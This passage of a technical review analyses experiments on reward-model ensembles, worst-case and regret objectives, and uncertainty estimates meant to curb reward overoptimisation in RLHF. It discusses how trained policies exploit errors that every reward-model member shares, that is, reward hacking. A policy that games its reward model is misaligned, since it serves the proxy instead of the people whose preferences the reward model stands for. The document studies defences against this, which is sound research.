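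Human disagreement also differs from random label flips. Yan and colleagues asked trained experts and outside annotators to judge the same 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other had a preference. Flipping 25% of labels at random therefore creates far more reversals than they observed, although an ensemble may still handle these more easily than fewer errors that all point the same way.

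The 64% agreement between AI annotators and experts was measured on 85 pairs that Yan and colleagues chose with a focus on cases where the two human groups had disagreed, so it doesn't show that AI annotators are less accurate than people.

### Errors that all members share

The five proxies in this experiment came from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues tested whether that matters by comparing ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better.

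They also found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards to a trained policy's responses. This is encouraging for ensembles, because taking the minimum reward relies on members disagreeing about unfamiliar responses. But the disagreement wasn't enough to stop reward hacking, because in some cases every member had a similar weakness that the policy learned to exploit.

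Adding members to an ensemble can't correct errors that all the members share. Taking the minimum of their scores catches most independent errors, but if a shared cause makes every member overrate a bad response in 5% of cases, the minimum will fail at least 5% of the time, however large the ensemble is.

Reward models pretrained with different seeds share fewer causes of error, but they still learn from the same human comparisons. Yan and colleagues propose adding both reward models trained on different datasets and scores from closed models such as GPT-4. This could help with quirks of one dataset, but a bias that most annotators have would presumably appear in most datasets.

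### Training with different values of λ

Yan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the mixed objective. They started with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the five-head reward model described earlier, trained on two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The reward model used only 2 of the 24 GPUs used for training, while the policy and the critic used 10 each.

They trained with PPO at six values of λ and tested each policy after 200 and 800 steps on 16 benchmarks. Fifteen of these report accuracy, including tests of science and general knowledge, reading comprehension, and school-level mathematics (GSM8K). The other, EQ-Bench, scores a model's understanding of emotions on a separate scale. The table gives the GSM8K and EQ-Bench scores, and the unweighted mean of the 15 accuracy scores, calculated from the published results.

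| | Mean of 15, 200 steps | Mean of 15, 800 steps | GSM8K, 800 steps | EQ-Bench, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | 62.8% | 33.2% | 64.9 |
| λ = 0 (minimum only) | 63.1% | 64.0% | 35.7% | 65.4 |
| λ = 0.2 | 63.1% | 64.0% | 35.7% | 65.6 |
| λ = 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% | 36.2% | 65.2 |
| λ = 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% | 36.4% | 65.0 |
| λ = 0.8 | 63.2% | 63.7% | 33.9% | 63.3 |
| λ = 1 (nominal only) | 62.8% | 63.0% | 31.5% | 62.4 |

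After 800 steps, including the minimum in some form is clearly better than training on the nominal reward alone. The policy trained at λ = 0.4 beats the one trained at λ = 1 (the nominal reward alone) on 13 of the 15 accuracy benchmarks and loses on the other two by less than 0.1 points each. The difference is largest on GSM8K, where training on the nominal reward lowered the score from 33.2% to 31.5%, while training at λ = 0.6 raised it to 36.4%. That is a gap of about 65 of the test's 1,319 problems between the two trained policies.

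The case for mixing is much weaker. The mean at λ = 0.4 is only 0.05 points above the mean at λ = 0. Each of these two policies wins on seven of the 16 benchmarks, and they tie on the other two. Even on GSM8K, the best mixed policy solves only about nine more problems than the policy trained on the minimum alone. At 200 steps, the mixed objective led by about 0.5 points at λ = 0.6, but the lead was gone by 800 steps.

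Yan and colleagues recommend the mixed objective because they consider pure worst-case training too cautious. If that were a serious problem here, the policy at λ = 0 should have fallen behind, but it didn't. One possible reason is that the heads mostly agreed, since all of them had learned to imitate the same first-stage model. The minimum would then have been only slightly lower than the nominal reward. Another is that, under the response-level version, λ = 0.6 still subtracts 40% of the gap between each response's nominal and lowest scores from its nominal score, which may already be enough to discourage the worst responses.

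Yan and colleagues report that λ = 0.4 improves accuracy by 2.42% over standard RLHF after 800 steps. To get this figure, they divide the change on each benchmark by the starting model's score, average the results, and subtract the corresponding average for λ = 1. In percentage points, the gain is 1.06. GSM8K accounts for about 40% of the 2.42% because its low starting score inflates its relative change. The same calculation gives 2.2% for λ = 0, which is higher than the 2.03% they report for λ = 0.6.

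One of their explanations conflicts with their own results. They say that standard RLHF reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that the mixed objective softened the decline. After 800 steps, accuracy had fallen from 63.81% to 63.59% with standard RLHF (λ = 1), and to 63.52% with the mixed objective at both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. The mixed objective's decline was larger, though only by 0.07 percentage points.

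The EQ-Bench results have a different problem. The same starting model scores 61.680 in the 200-step table and 64.901 in the 800-step table. If the lower score is right, every policy had improved by step 800. If the higher score is right, the policies at λ = 0.8 and λ = 1 were worse than the starting model at step 800, and all six policies were worse than it at step 200. The ranking of the policies at step 800 is the same either way, but the claim that standard RLHF damaged this ability depends on which score is correct.

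The results for λ = 1 at 200 steps are also odd. Five of the 16 scores are identical to the starting model's, including EQ-Bench to three decimal places, and three more are within 0.01 points. Either training on the nominal reward had barely changed the model by then, or some figures were copied by mistake. If the nominal run did start that slowly, comparing runs after equal numbers of steps doesn't compare them at equal distances from the reference policy. Plotting the scores against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

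The tables also give only one score for each setting, with no spread across training seeds. Noise in the test questions probably doesn't explain the advantage over λ = 1, because it appears on so many benchmarks. But all the benchmarks test the same pair of trained policies, so one unlucky run at λ = 1 could lower many scores together. The gradual decline from λ = 0.4 to λ = 1 is some evidence against this, because it involves four separate runs, but it can't show whether differences as small as those between λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 are real.

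None of these benchmarks measures whether people prefer the trained policy's answers, which is what the reward model was meant to predict. The results are better evidence that optimising the minimum reward limits damage to the policy's other abilities, and perhaps improves some of them, than that it prevents overoptimisation of the learned reward.

### Minimum, mean and maximum

In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues trained one policy on the minimum of the five heads and another on the maximum, each for 1,000 steps with tests every 200. The policy trained on the minimum did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, worse on three, and the same on one. On some tasks, such as science questions, the policy trained on the maximum improved faster at first but later declined, while the other kept improving.

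The benchmarks are not independent, since three are rounds of the same test of logical inference, two are versions of the same science exam, and two are versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. If they were independent and the two methods equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. The published comparison gives the winner on each benchmark but not the margin.

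The maximum is useful for testing whether overrating responses does more harm than underrating them, but few designers would consider training on it. The mean is a more realistic alternative, but performance when training on it also tended to decline after 800 steps. The mixed objective with λ = 0.6 outperformed the mean on most of the benchmarks where PPO had a noticeable effect.

This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, who found that under label noise, optimising the mean led to overoptimisation but optimising the minimum did not. The agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat, because the two experiments used different models, reward-model training and measures of success. However, both appear to have taken the minimum separately for each response, so neither tests the policy-level minimum that the exact results and the statistical guarantees support.

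### Worst-case value against regret

A 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a much less favourable result for worst-case training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against a proxy reward model with 184 million parameters, using prompts from HH-RLHF and limiting responses to 128 tokens. The gold reward came from a larger model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of held-out pairs. They used no KL penalty, trained for 300 updates and averaged their main curves over five seeds.

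Their table reports the highest gold reward each method reached during training. All rewards are gains over the starting model.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, soft version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Robust regret, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
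| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Optimising worst-case value gave the poorest results. Worst-case value here means the minimum over the ball of rewards described earlier, whose budget limits the sum of absolute errors, rather than the minimum of an ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the resulting penalty, which ignores how the proxy ranks the responses.

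This can be severe at their standard budget of 40, with 16 responses sampled for each prompt. If those 16 were the only possible responses, the worst-case policy would choose among them with equal probability whenever the lowest score was less than 2.5 below the average, losing all the information in the proxy's ranking. The regret policy would still weakly favour higher-scoring responses. As long as the highest score was also within 2.5 of the average, it would give a response that scored 1 above the average a probability of 8.75% instead of 6.25%.

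This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that ignored the proxy wouldn't have gained 2.55 in proxy reward. The worst-case policy moved about as far from the starting model as the soft regret policy and got about as much proxy reward, but much less gold reward. So it wasn't excessively cautious in the ordinary sense of staying close to the starting model.

The training update seems a more likely cause. The derivative of the worst-case objective subtracts the whole budget from the response with the highest probability. If the code does this within each group of 16 responses, with a budget of 40, before GRPO standardises the rewards, the most probable response gets an advantage of about −3.9 whatever its quality. A difference of 1 in reward between two other responses becomes a difference of only about 0.1 in advantage. The policy still learns slowly from the proxy, but the strongest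 effect of training is to push it away from its most likely responses. If that leads to more unusual text, where the proxy is less reliable, the policy could earn as much proxy reward as before but less gold reward.

The hard version of robust regret instead adds the budget to one response, chosen for its high proxy score and low probability. Reinforcing a high-scoring response may be why the method reached 1.17. It still finished below PPO and GRPO, so replacing value with regret wasn't enough on its own to beat ordinary training.

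The soft version did beat them, but its success is hard to attribute to the theory. Its published formula makes the bonus close to zero when the sampled responses differ greatly in probability, and without the bonus the method is GRPO. If the code follows the formula, the lead of 0.16 over GRPO needs another explanation.

Tuning is one possible explanation for the difference between methods. Wang and colleagues describe a search over at least 35 settings for robust regret, using validation prompts scored by the gold model, but they don't describe a similar search for the other methods. Their table of peaks also omits the spread across seeds. In addition, a developer would need the gold reward to know when to stop at the peak. A method that declines slowly after its peak would be safer in practice than one that collapses, but the peak alone doesn't distinguish them.

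### Why did these ensembles do worse than one model?

The two ensembles in this experiment also lost to PPO with a single proxy. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, but they compared an ensemble with its own members, while Wang and colleagues used a single proxy from outside the ensembles. The ensembles had five members built on small general-purpose language encoders, such as MiniLM and DistilBERT. The single proxy was a reward model that had already learned from human preferences and was then trained further on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model.

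The members had different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found helpful, but this apparently didn't make up for starting from weaker models. A fairer test would have used five reward models of the same quality as the single proxy. Wang and colleagues also implemented the minimum of the five as an extra check, standardising each member's scores first, but they don't report the results, which would have given the most direct comparison between an ensemble minimum and robust regret.

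Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with proxy reward models of different quality. Overoptimisation was more severe with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods gave similar results. A robust objective has little to correct when the reward model already ranks responses well. Wang and colleagues also note that a very weak proxy limits every method.

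This dependence makes it hard to apply numbers from one experiment to another. A developer would need to know how often the reward model and the true reward disagree on the trained policy's responses, which the gold model provides in these experiments. The gold model also labels the main proxy's training data, so the proxy's errors come from limited data and capacity rather than biased annotators. The same is true of Coste and colleagues' experiments, apart from the randomly flipped labels.

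### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. In *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024), Debangshu Banerjee and Aditya Gopalan instead trained several linear heads on top of one pretrained model and penalised responses whose rewards were uncertain. They prove that a policy trained this way carries less risk than one trained on the estimated reward alone, and they report that their experiments with a language model agree with the theory. The lower risk doesn't imply a higher average reward, because a variance penalty can reduce risk by giving up good responses on which the heads disagree.

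In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Xiaoying Zhang, Jean-Francois Ton and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model instead of using an ensemble. This gives an ellipsoid of plausible rewards like the one described earlier, and the policy trains against the worst reward function in that set. Because the same reward function has to apply to all responses, this is closer to the policy-level minimum than the ensemble experiments are. They tested the method on HH-RLHF and on summarising Reddit posts, and reported better results in evaluations that included human judgments.

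All these methods depend on the quality of the uncertainty estimates, which *RewardUQ* examined directly. It compared four ways of producing them:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model,
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added throughout the model,
- a model trained with DPO that randomly switches off some of its internal units each time it scores a response,
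- a single linear head with an ellipsoid around its parameters.

The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The test was RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons. A method counts as confident about a pair if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. A confident correct answer raises the method's ranking score, and a confident mistake lowers it, by about 2.3 times as much for a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

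The linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. Both methods leave the language model fixed, so they did much better when that model had already been trained to predict rewards. Most earlier work started from general language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that much of it could have produced better uncertainty estimates with a different starting model. This applies to Yan and colleagues, whose five heads started from a general chat model.

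Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Overconfidence is a particular concern when taking the minimum over an ensemble, because if the members become more accurate but also more certain of their remaining mistakes, they will disagree less often when they are wrong.

The intervals seemed well calibrated, with an average error below 0.01 for the two model sizes examined in detail. But the measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, so an interval from 0 to 100% would have no error. Calibration is therefore informative only alongside the ranking score, which penalises intervals too wide to separate the responses.

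The stray offsets mentioned earlier can also widen the intervals. Suppose five heads score one response at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every head scores the first response exactly 1 higher. But each response's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so intervals one standard deviation either side of the mean overlap, and the ensemble counts as unconfident. The differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of zero, which shows that the heads agree completely on the comparison.
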